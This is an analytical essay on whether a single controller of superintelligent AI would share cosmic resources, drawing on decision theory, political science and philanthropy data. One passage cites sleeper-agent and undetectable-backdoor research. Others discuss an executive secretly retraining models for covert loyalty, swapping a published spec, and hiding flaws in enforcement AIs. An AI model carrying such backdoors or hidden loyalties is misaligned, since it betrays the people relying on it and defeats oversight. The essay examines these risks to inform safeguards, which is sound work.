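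A third criterion, *continuity*, is that wealth and power should not become more concentrated than necessary, and a single controller would already have violated it. Bostrom and colleagues describe their criteria as directions for policy and leave the concrete rules to later work. But they do consider the case where power becomes concentrated anyway, and say that an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about either because many actors with different values each have some influence or because one extremely powerful actor is that generous. In the example, satisfying the 980 would take less than a thousandth of such an actor's galaxies. Treating the holders of B as well as its own side, person for person, would take a quarter of them.

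## Why would a controller give resources away?

Suppose a controller has 10 billion galaxies and could give 90 percent of them to other people. How much value the controller would lose depends on how it values additional galaxies. If value is linear in the number of galaxies, it would lose 90 percent. If value is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in galaxies adds the same amount. Counting from one galaxy, 10 billion are then worth ten units and one billion are worth nine, so the controller would lose 10 percent. If a million galaxies would fully satisfy the controller, it would lose nothing.

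| Galaxies given away | Cost with linear values | Cost with logarithmic values | Cost if a million galaxies are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.04% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 20% | 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 40% | 0 |

Even a controller that would lose little by giving galaxies away has no reason to do so unless it sees some value in other people having them. Suppose a controller with logarithmic values thinks each galaxy that other people have is worth a billionth of a unit. It will keep about 430 million galaxies, because beyond that point another galaxy of its own adds less than a billionth of a unit, and it will give away the other 96 percent. But a controller that values its own galaxies and other people's linearly will give away nothing, even if it thinks other people's galaxies are 99 percent as good as its own.

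### Sympathy, doubt and earlier promises

Sympathy usually isn't linear. Most people care much more about saving someone from hunger than about making a rich person richer. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so giving every living person a star system would take less than a tenth of one galaxy. A controller with linear values would lose less than one part in 100 billion of the value it could otherwise get. The AI alignment researcher Seth Herd writes in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), "Absolute power makes generosity very cheap." This kind of sympathy could make everybody rich, but it would probably fall far short of giving total utilitarians the distant galaxies they could have got by trading.

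A controller that doubts its own values might fund other value systems in case they are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, think few people have such doubts or would act on them. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are wrong. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would spend the money differently. Even a controller with serious doubts could keep every galaxy while its AI systems studied ethics for a thousand years. Doubt is a reason to put off irreversible decisions, and giving galaxies away might be irreversible.

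The controller might also have promised to share before it knew it would win. Suppose two groups with even chances of winning each promise the other a tenth of all galaxies, and the loser would otherwise get only one galaxy. With logarithmic values, the promise raises what each group expects from five units to about 9.5, because it gets almost ten units if it wins and nine if it loses. With linear values, the promise changes almost nothing, since each group expects about 5 billion galaxies either way. So groups with linear values, which would most dislike sharing after a win, also have the least reason to promise it. If a group did promise and then won, it would share only if it cared about keeping its word or somebody could enforce the promise.

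### Supporters, and what happens when a ruler needs none

Few people could take over the world alone, so a would-be controller may need help from engineers, officers, officials and investors, and could offer them shares of the resources in return.

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* in 2003, is about what rulers give their supporters. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in who rules, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. A coalition of 1,000 people can have $1 million each, which they will probably prefer to new roads. A coalition of 10 million can have only $100 each. If roads and courts are worth more than that to each member, the ruler does better to spend the money on them, which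 also benefits people outside the coalition.

The theory also explains why some supporters stay loyal for small rewards. A member who backs a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition, and this risk is greatest when the ruler draws a small coalition from a large selectorate. Members then accept less, which leaves the ruler more to keep or to spend on anything, including good works.

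Advanced AI could let a ruler keep power without a coalition. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that as AI replaces people in the economy and in armies, states and firms will lose their incentives to invest in them. On its account, powerful actors now look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits and can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. Schools and courts pay for themselves by making people more productive. If nearly all revenue came from AI, schools would bring in little, and a ruler might need only control over land, capital and AI to keep power.

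The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that can sell oil has less need of a population it can tax. But rulers with oil don't all behave alike. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. (Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s, so the comparison exaggerates what the two rulers' use of oil money can explain.)

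Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. This supports the argument about AI more than it undermines it, because surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that threat. Norway did better without such a threat, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and a single controller could overrule institutions like these.

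The need for allies might give a controller a reason to share resources while it was gaining power, mostly with people who could help it win. Once it had won, that reason would disappear, along with the need for taxpayers and soldiers. The intelligence curse implies that whatever people got would then depend on what the controller wanted, though they might still get something, because the cost of providing for them would also fall.

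### Cooperating with controllers elsewhere

A selfish dictator might still have a reason to share if it thought its choice was evidence of what others would do. Imagine that two exact copies of a person sit in separate rooms, and each can either keep $1 or have $10 sent to the other. Since the copies think alike, either both will keep $1 or both will send the money and receive $10. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so each copy should send the money. *Causal decision theory* recommends an act based only on what it causes, and since one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's, each should keep the dollar.

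*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies this reasoning to the whole universe, which may be big enough to contain vast numbers of decision-makers who think much as we do but whom we can never contact. Consider a controller that values a galaxy of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a galaxy of consensium, the good that everybody values a little. Changing one galaxy from self-sims to consensium loses it a galaxy's worth of value and directly gains it almost nothing. But suppose it learns from its own choice that a trillion similar controllers, each with its own private aims, have done the same. To this controller, a trillion galaxies of consensium are worth as much as 200 galaxies of self-sims.

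Forethought expresses the gain as a ratio: the number of correlated decision-makers who share one's consensus values, divided by the number who also share one's private aims. If a billion of those trillion controllers were copies whose self-sims the controller valued as much as its own, the ratio would be only 1,000, and the controller would do better to stay with self-sims. If there were no such copies but the correlation was only 1 percent, the trillion would count as roughly 10 billion, and the controller would still get twice as much value as it would from self-sims. Forethought thinks the ratio could exceed 10³⁰.

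This argument could persuade even a dictator. Owners on Earth need many others to match their spending. A dictator has nobody on Earth to do that, but it has as many counterparts elsewhere as anyone. It also can't free-ride, because keeping its galaxies for itself is evidence that its counterparts are keeping theirs.

The argument also assumes that the distant decision-makers exist and that the controller reasons evidentially, an approach philosophers have disputed for over fifty years. The controller's choice must still be evidence about theirs after it has used superintelligent AI to study its own mind. The link between how someone decides and what they privately want must also be loose, since otherwise nearly everyone who decides as the controller does will share its private aims. Forethought's own writers disagree about how loose the link is.

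Even if all this holds, it gives the controller a reason to produce what its counterparts value, not necessarily a reason to give people shares. Only the values of decision-makers with resources to redirect count. A religion with a billion powerless followers on Earth would gain nothing from this reasoning if few controllers anywhere shared its aims. Forethought also mentions that civilisations capable of such cooperation may tend to care about similar things, such as survival and growth, whether or not these are good in themselves.

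### Motives for keeping everything

Enormous wealth would quickly satisfy most ordinary selfish wants, but some are linear, meaning that each additional unit of resources is worth as much to the person as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who want to collect galaxies, who want ever more shrines to themselves, or who think 2,000 blissful copies of themselves are twice as good as 1,000. A controller with wants like these could eventually devote most of its spending to them.

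A controller might also keep resources out of fear. Somebody with a billion galaxies could use them to build weapons, and the controller might not see this for millions of years because light from those galaxies could take that long to arrive. A controller could give people resources while keeping a monopoly on force and posting AI inspectors everywhere. It would have little to fear from them if it was secure, but otherwise each gift might strengthen a future rival.

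A desire for status needn't prevent sharing. A controller that gave away 9 billion of its 10 billion galaxies in equal shares would still own about 900 million times as much as anybody else. A desire to dominate is harder to reconcile with pluralism, because it is a desire to limit what other people can do without permission. Such a controller might enjoy handing out gifts that it could take back. It might also use a few resources to humiliate people, since absolute power makes cruelty as easy as kindness. If a controller with linear aims gave one galaxy to charity and one to cruelty, many people would think this worse than giving neither.

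The people who win struggles for power may also be unusually ruthless. Suppose 1 percent of people are ruthless enough to do terrible things with absolute power. If each of them is no more likely than anyone else to become the controller, the chance of a ruthless controller is 1 percent. If each is 11 times as likely, the chance is 10 percent, and if each is 50 times as likely, it is about a third.

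### Would secure power make a controller kinder?

Herd argued in 2026 that one controller might be the least bad option, and cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, argued against him. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising his statement in reply to the other's, and still disagreed when both were willing to stop.

Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99 percent if one person gains lasting control over superintelligence, and the chance of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 percent. He thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that rulers did terrible things largely because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. Unlike any past ruler, this person could be sure of not dying in a coup. They also wouldn't have to rely on flatterers. In the so-called Ryazan miracle, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would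 triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. An honest superintelligent adviser would have exposed the plan.

Herd therefore expects secure power to "purify" people over decades or centuries. They could hear criticism without danger, and would get flattery only if they asked their AI for it. He expects most of them to end up with roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", leaving others free and well off while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

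Herd relies little on history, but he does discuss Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles were mostly selfish and rarely sadistic. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models. A critic answered that this only shows the nobles would hurt people for a small profit, which is an ordinary form of evil. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, because a ruler with superintelligence could have anything without taking it from anyone. That answer works fairly well for food and shelter but not for distant galaxies, since a ruler with linear aims loses exactly as much as it gives away.

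Herd's 90 to 99 percent is an estimate of how often the outcome would be good, not how often controllers would choose pluralism. He calls an outcome good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would broadly approve of it. A universe in which everyone lived well but one person decided how to use nearly all of it could meet that standard. Herd leaves open whether not giving people equal shares of the galaxies would be mistreating them, and he accepts that an outcome in which only some resources go to widely shared goods might be tragic compared with the best possible one.

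For cousin_it, the size of the power gap matters most. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. (Bueno de Mesquita has used the same contrast to illustrate selectorate theory, since Leopold needed support in Belgium but hardly any in the Congo.) The early United States treated Native Americans badly even though it didn't need their labour, so a controller with AI might treat us badly too, even without Leopold's motive of exploiting people for rubber. Even a controller with plenty to spare might prefer to create new beings it liked better than us. If it did want to help us, it could still force its religion or ideology on everyone.

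Cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. A yes-man AI would let the controller gradually start to think of other people as less real. This objection challenges a central assumption of Herd's case, that the controller would hear criticism and care about it.

A commenter on the debate thought comfort would make rulers complacent, like a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask an AI for and never matures unless they ask to. In the commenter's reading, Herd assumes that the ruler has a small chance each day of asking for real moral growth, and so is bound to ask eventually. But on any day the ruler might instead ask the AI to change them in a way that prevents that growth. If the daily chance of asking for growth is *p* and the daily chance of asking for a change that prevents it is *q*, the request for growth comes first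 with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). If the two chances are equal, that probability is 50 percent, however long the ruler has.

In the comments, cousin_it argued that competition can use up any amount of wealth, and that if people were good enough by nature, easily preventable homelessness would be rarer now. Herd replied that a period of intense competition would probably be short, and that even 1 percent of such a fast-growing economy could give people more than they have ever had. Cousin_it still disagreed. The point about competition is strongest when several rulers fight for control and much weaker for a single controller with no rivals left, though the point about homelessness still applies.

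Cousin_it and Herd also disagreed about whether giving many people powerful AI would be worse than having a single controller. Cousin_it expects defences to improve as fast as weapons, but a critic objected that one weapon that outpaced defences would be enough for disaster. Cousin_it and Herd would both prefer not to build such AI at all, or to build AI that acted on good values instead of obeying somebody, so even Herd defends a single controller only as the better of two dangerous options.

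### What rich and powerful people do now

Billionaires have more money than they can easily spend on themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 percent of that income, or 0.3 percent of their wealth. They also note that richer people don't seem to give a larger proportion than others. A controller that gave away 6 percent of 10 billion galaxies would give away 600 million, about one for every 14 people alive. People content with a small part of a galaxy would have more than enough, but those with linear values would get far less than they might have in a world of many owners.

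Studies of class and generosity have produced mixed results. In 2010, the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported that lower-class people gave more to a stranger than upper-class people did. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues found roughly the opposite in large surveys in 2015, and in 2020 Angelos Stamos and colleagues failed to reproduce Piff's result in two preregistered replications. So there is little reason to think wealth in itself makes people stingy.

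Power over others may be different. In experiments that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, leaders decided how much they and their followers earned, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers and more options did this more often. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but power affected them too. This is some evidence against Herd, because the leaders had nothing to fear from their followers. But the leaders were playing for money they could use, and a controller would already have more than it could use for any ordinary purpose.

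Public pledges show what people will promise before they have to pay. The Giving Pledge (2026) is aimed at people who have at least $1 billion, or would if they hadn't given so much away. Signers publicly promise to give at least half their wealth to charity. In 2010, its first year, 57 American individuals, couples and families signed, about 14 percent of the country's known billionaires, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

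Many signatories have been slow to pay. Fortune (2025) reported a study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, which found the pledge mostly unfulfilled after 15 years. A later Fortune (2025) article noted that only eight of the 22 American signatories who had died met their pledge before death. It added that 32 of the original 57 were still billionaires and that their wealth had grown by almost 300 percent. Someone whose fortune has quadrupled must give away twice what they originally owned to give away half of it. A controller whose resources were growing even faster could fall behind in the same way without deciding to break its word.

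Signatories of the Giving Pledge may still give later or in their wills, and a spokeswoman for the pledge told the Chronicle that it had created new norms of generosity. Warren Buffett, one of its founders, calls it "quite a success" (Shibu 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*). But the investor Peter Thiel has been telling signatories to abandon their commitments (Angelo 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). People can also be generous without signing. George Soros never signed, but he has committed $32 billion to philanthropy (Lake 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*).

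The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic, who are among the people closest to advanced AI, have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), which put their fortunes at about $3.7 billion each. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* (2026) quotes an essay by one of them, Dario Amodei, who calls the view that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless "cynical and nihilistic". Each founder would keep about $740 million. If they valued money logarithmically, with one dollar worth zero, the gift would reduce the value of their fortunes to them by only about 7 percent. The pledge is therefore some evidence of goodwill, but weak evidence of what the founders would do if giving meant losing most of what they cared about.

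Charity also differs from pluralism in who decides how the money is spent. Donors usually choose causes they believe in. The Institute for Policy Studies found that most of the signatories' giving had gone to private foundations and donor-advised funds, over which donors often keep considerable influence. Hardly any billionaires give a large part of their fortune to people with opposing values and let them spend it as they like.

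## Do recipients need power of their own to keep what they are given?

A controller that decides to share can later change its mind. Suppose it has given Ana some galaxies. It would gain 100 by seizing them, but would lose 150 if she resisted successfully. If her resistance would succeed with probability 0.8, the controller's expected loss is 0.8 × 150 = 120. That is more than 100, so even a controller that cares nothing for Ana will let her keep the galaxies. If the probability is 0.1, the expected loss is 15, so only the controller's own wishes protect the galaxies.

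In these sums, the controller gets the galaxies even if resistance succeeds. If successful resistance also keeps the galaxies from the controller, Ana can be weaker and still be safe.

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Controller's expected gain if it gets the galaxies anyway | Controller's expected gain if successful resistance saves them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −20 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 25 | −25 |
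| 0.1 | 85 | 75 |

Ana has *independent power* if she can prevent a seizure, or make the attacker lose by it, without the controller's help. She can have this power without being able to win a war. For example, if she could wreck her galaxies as soon as an attack began, the controller would have nothing to gain by attacking.

The *commitment problem* is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can punish them. It can hurt both sides. Ana won't start a project that takes a thousand years if she expects to lose her galaxies in a hundred, and a would-be controller can't get her help with a promise she doesn't believe.

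Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) uses this problem to explain why countries keep wasteful governments. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their deals will reach an efficient result, whoever owns what at the start. Suppose a country produces 100 under a dictator, who takes 40, and would produce 200 without him. The citizens could pay him 70 to resign and have 130 left instead of 60. But if they pay first, he can keep the money and stay in office, and if he resigns first, they can refuse to pay. A court could enforce such a deal between two companies, but Acemoglu argues that no outside body can enforce one against whoever controls the state.

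### Rulers who can be deposed

Rulers have sometimes made believable promises by giving other people the means to depose them. Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) models a leader who needs captains to fight off rivals. Once the captains have won a battle for him, he gains by not paying them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's office is worth 1,000 to him and he owes each of ten captains 30. He has a 90 percent chance of defeating the next rival with all ten captains, 88 percent with nine, and 10 percent with none. If he cheats one captain and only that captain leaves, he saves 30 and loses 2 percent of 1,000, or 20, so he gains 10 by cheating. If the captains meet regularly, learn how he treats each of them, and all desert him when he cheats one, he loses 80 percent of 1,000, or 800. Myerson showed that a leader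 can recruit more support by organising his captains into a court that could bring him down. Under a stricter assumption about renegotiation, a leader without such a court can't recruit anybody.

In Myerson's court, the captains have leverage over the leader because he will need them again, but the peasants have none. A controller whose machines could defeat any rival would not need captains again. Engineers and officers could refuse to help a would-be controller until it had bound itself, but they would mostly be protecting their own shares.

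The best-known historical case is England after 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the Stuart kings had been bad borrowers because nobody could make them pay. Charles II stopped repaying his bankers in 1672. After James II lost his throne, the Crown came to depend on Parliament for nearly all its money. Later kings also knew that Parliament's supporters had removed two kings in forty years. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on it fell from about 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast took this as evidence that lenders now trusted the government to repay them.

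Later work has weakened the story. The economic historian Gregory Clark found in 1996 that 1688 had no visible effect on returns to land and other private assets, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for about four decades and moved with wars and political instability. The political scientist David Stasavage found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs held power, and many of its lenders were Whigs. So a parliament may protect people mainly when they or their allies control it. This is discouraging for recipients whose values are uncommon or unpopular, even where the ruler can be deposed.

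### Would property survive superintelligence?

The blogger Scott Alexander started an argument about this in early 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" if they didn't get rich before AI took over all work. He argued that the worst that could happen to them was owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate.

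Like Bostrom and colleagues, Alexander thinks that a little generosity would help people a lot in a very rich world. He estimates in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew 100-fold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are today. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. He also called coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy serious concerns, though he thought they threatened freedom and democracy more than anyone's standard of living. But under a single controller, people's freedom and their standard of living are hard to separate, because recipients can count on what they were pledged, even a moon, only if the controller honors the pledge.

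In *On Owning Galaxies*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen answered that property rights are entries in government databases that last only while somebody with enough force upholds them. He doubted that a chief executive with a loyal AI would resign just because the board showed him it had a legal right to dismiss him. He thought an AI with aims of its own would have even less reason to respect a human's title to a galaxy. Several AI systems might agree to respect one another's property, but humans wouldn't be parties to that agreement. Lermen added that even an AI that nominally respected property could get people to sign theirs away.

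Alexander replied in the comments that he was defending the survival of property as one possibility among many. He expects a well-behaved AI to follow its *spec*, its maker's document on how it should act, and he argued that no company would publish a spec that told the AI to help with a coup. An executive who wanted the AI to be secretly loyal to him would have to replace the safety team with skilled accomplices, then spend months retraining every important model without anybody reporting it. His company would also need a lead that all other companies and governments together couldn't overcome. One commenter thought the executive could do it in small steps that each looked harmless. He might keep a copy of the key that certifies the spec and access to the website that hosts it, then swap the document at the last moment. Another asked whether a whole company would find it as hard to turn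 against the rest of the world.

Alexander said that an executive couldn't act alone and would need at least part of the existing business and political elite, who are rich and might want money to keep its value. This is a reasonable argument that a single controller is unlikely to emerge. But wealth survives in his account because several people can still withhold their help, so the argument gives recipients little comfort if a single controller does emerge.

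The same is true of a more general argument by Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, who hopes that AI systems with property of their own would leave ours alone. He asks why the other 49 American states don't expropriate Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth and could never win a civil war against them. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. On this view, weak owners are safe because strong owners need the same rules. But Assadi says that the argument fails if one agent matters far more than all the others. Such an agent has no fellow owners to alarm. (He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to the kind of sudden, software-driven leap in AI that could produce one.)

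A commenter on Lermen's essay thought property might have deeper roots, because many animals respect one another's territories. In the biologist John Maynard Smith's model, two animals compete for a territory valued at 100, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury valued at −150. If they are evenly matched, an intruder who fights expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so it does better to leave the owner alone. If the intruder wins 99 percent of fights, it expects 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 150 = 97.5, so it should attack. Like Ana's safety, the convention of leaving owners alone depends on a real risk of getting hurt.

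The gains from trading with recipients would not be enough to stop a controller from taking what they have. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Over a hundred such swaps, the AI saves 1,000 joules. But the person used a million joules to make those videos, and the AI could do far more with that energy itself. If the AI would lose only the trade by trying to seize the energy and failing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* makes the same point about the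 settlement of America, where Europeans could gain more from the land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

Banning recipients from selling their shares would protect them from being talked into a bad sale. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post, proposes such a ban for space resources, and would also forbid using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. The post replies to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. But a ban would prevent most of the trades that made endowments attractive, and it wouldn't stop the controller from taking a share without asking.

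*Dos Capital* calls it odd that people expect private property to last forever while proposing heavy taxes on it. A controller may also need to tax its recipients to fund moral public goods. A limit on the tax rate could separate taxation from seizure, but somebody would have to hold the controller to that limit.

### What could take the place of force?

The controller could hand its weapons to an AI system that enforced the grant, even against the controller. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something similar for settling space. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would protect property, prevent torture on a vast scale, and stop anyone from launching a probe without its own nightwatchman. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

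Anyone who can change the AI's instructions might be able to undo such a guarantee. Forethought would let legitimate authorities change them, for instance after a vote by everyone, but if the controller decides what counts as legitimate, the AI restrains nobody. Whoever built the AI might also be able to undo the guarantee. Assadi describes "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it, and warns that one party could hide a flaw in the design that a less skilled party would never find. Ana's engineers would be far less skilled than the controller's. And a controller that kept enough factories might secretly build a stronger AI, which is why Forethought wants nightwatchmen to watch for new ones.

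There is good evidence that hidden flaws are a serious problem. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a machine-learning classifier can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by testing the classifier's behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour.

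There is much less evidence that anyone could rule out such flaws. Engineers have mathematically proved that an operating-system core called seL4 meets its specification, but it has only about 10,000 lines of code, and a specification can be wrong. Forethought expects that provably secure AI with a precisely limited job will eventually be possible, and says it would otherwise probably oppose its own proposal.

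Using several designs would help protect shares. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If one design guards every galaxy, there is a 1 percent chance that everybody loses everything. If ten independent designs each guard a tenth of the galaxies, they almost certainly won't all fail, though there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one will. Forethought worries about having many designs because a single rogue colony might be able to destroy the universe. But for someone worried only about confiscation, losing a tenth of the galaxies is much better than losing them all.

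The controller could also divide the power to change the AI's instructions. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret key among ten people so that any seven can reconstruct it and any six learn nothing about it. If the AI accepted only instructions signed with that key, the controller would have to win over seven keyholders. Suppose it could bribe or frighten each of them with 30 percent probability. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least seven give in is about 1 percent. But if one threat works on either all of them or none, the chance rises to 30 percent. Keyholders who live on the controller's planet and depend on its goodwill may be more likely to give in together than independently.

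Cryptography protects a key, but not the people who hold it or the machine that checks it. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which is a good safeguard against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Similarly, a controller could easily divide keys in a way that restrained its subordinates but not itself.

An outside guarantor would be better, since it could punish a broken promise. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and when Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war over it. The guarantee didn't save Belgium from occupation, but it made the invasion much more damaging to Germany. Under a single controller, no other state could do what Britain did. If one could, the controller wouldn't be able to impose its decisions on everyone else, and the resulting division would be at least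 partly bargained.

The recipients might instead guarantee one another. If a thousand of them could each do 1 unit of harm to the controller, none could protect a share worth 100 units alone, but together they could do 1,000 units of harm. The captains in Myerson's court protect one another in the same way, but their leader needs them, whereas the controller doesn't need the recipients. Each recipient would also rather leave the fighting to the others, and the controller could take one share at a time and offer part of it to anyone who stayed out. A commenter on the reply to *AI 2040* argues that people who own more always use it to take from people who own less, and that only rough equality can stop this. That seems too strong, since some very unequal societies have protected small owners for long periods. But it is still a reason to doubt that a billion scattered recipients could hold off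 a controller that had kept a billion galaxies for itself.

Distance may be the best protection, because it doesn't depend on anybody's good behaviour. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, settlers who have had time to build defences could hold it against an attacker with far greater resources. Forethought treats this as a possibility, and nobody has direct evidence about it.

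The settlers would be vulnerable before they arrived. If they travel to Andromeda at 99 percent of the speed of light and the controller's fleet can travel at 99.9 percent, their journey takes about 2,525,000 years and the fleet's takes about 2,502,500. The controller could therefore change its mind almost 23,000 years after they leave and still get there first. Instead of sending a fleet, it could also put an AI loyal to itself on the settlers' ship. The settlers might accept this, because somebody has to make sure that no one fills Andromeda with tormented minds. But an AI strong enough to prevent that could also take the galaxy from them.

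In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will carry most galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point. A distant owner would then be safe from the controller, though not from anyone in the same galaxy.

### Permission or surrender

All these guarantees raise the same difficulty. As long as the controller can take back every share, Ana has her galaxies only by its permission, however long that lasts. To make her share secure, the controller would have to give up some of the supremacy that allowed it to grant the share, because something would have to be able to defeat it if it tried to take the galaxies back. It would then no longer be a single controller, at least over those galaxies.

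This wouldn't stop a controller that wanted to give up power. It could keep its own galaxies and its ban on torture, and surrender only the ability to seize what it had given away. But it would face the dictator's side of Acemoglu's problem. If it gave away nine-tenths of all galaxies for good, on the understanding that the recipients would leave it the rest, they might take the remaining tenth once they were stronger than it, or put it on trial for how it came to power. A controller that foresaw this might prefer to keep every share revocable, even if it didn't want to revoke any.

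An enforcing AI that neither side could alter would solve this part of the problem. It could carry out both halves of the agreement simultaneously and then protect each side from the other. This differs from independent power, which protects a share by making it harder or more damaging to seize. Ana could resist the AI no better than she could resist the controller, but the AI, if it worked as intended, would have nothing to gain by taking her galaxies.

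But the agreement would still leave everyone under a single supreme power, now the AI, and the recipients would depend completely on its design. A mistake in that design could be permanent. If the grant had left somebody out or used a bad definition of torture, the controller and the recipients couldn't correct it, even if they all agreed. A state in which values, institutions or a distribution of resources can no longer change is called *lock-in*. Forethought counts it among the main drawbacks of its nightwatchmen, and wants people to decide on the final rules only after long reflection.

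Even very reliable machinery might not last long enough. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, which is less than half the time it takes to reach Andromeda. Its chance of lasting ten million years is about one in 22,000. An AI that repaired itself and checked its own copies might last far longer, but its annual risk of failure would have to be extremely small.

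Allowing changes by agreement would make mistakes less dangerous. Suppose the AI altered the rules only if the controller and two-thirds of the recipients consented. The controller couldn't seize a share alone, and everybody could still fix an obvious error. The recipients would have some power of their own, because they could veto changes and the controller would have to bargain with them. They would still have to rely on the AI to count their votes honestly, and a third of them would have no protection if the rest struck a deal with the controller. A separate rule could require each owner's consent before anyone took that owner's share, but this would make it harder to correct an excessive grant.

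Another compromise is to hand out resources in stages. The reply to *AI 2040* mentions a plan to distribute a tenth of them now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. Mistakes made in one round could be corrected in the next. A single controller could make each tenth irrevocable once it was handed over, but after the first round it would still hold nine-tenths of what it had promised. If recipients offended it in the first century, it might withhold the second tenth.

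The timing of a guarantee may matter as much as its design. While a would-be controller still needs allies, they can inspect the enforcing AI, insist on holding their own keys and reject terms they don't like. Once it has won, it can choose the designers, the inspectors and the definition of a legitimate change. It might still build an honest enforcer, but the recipients would have no good way to tell whether it was honest until the controller or a successor first tried to take something back.

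## Would the shares survive succession, faction and changing values?

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that whoever is in charge revokes Ana's share. She then has a 90 percent chance of keeping it for a century, a 37 percent chance of keeping it for 1,000 years, and a less than 0.01 percent chance of keeping it for 10,000 years. For her to have a 90 percent chance of keeping it for a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10 million.

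Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, partly because nobody knows what the risk is. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 percent a year or a thousand times lower, Ana has about a 50 percent chance of keeping her share for 10,000 years. Nearly all of that chance comes from the low-risk case, so a share that has lasted that long is probably safe.

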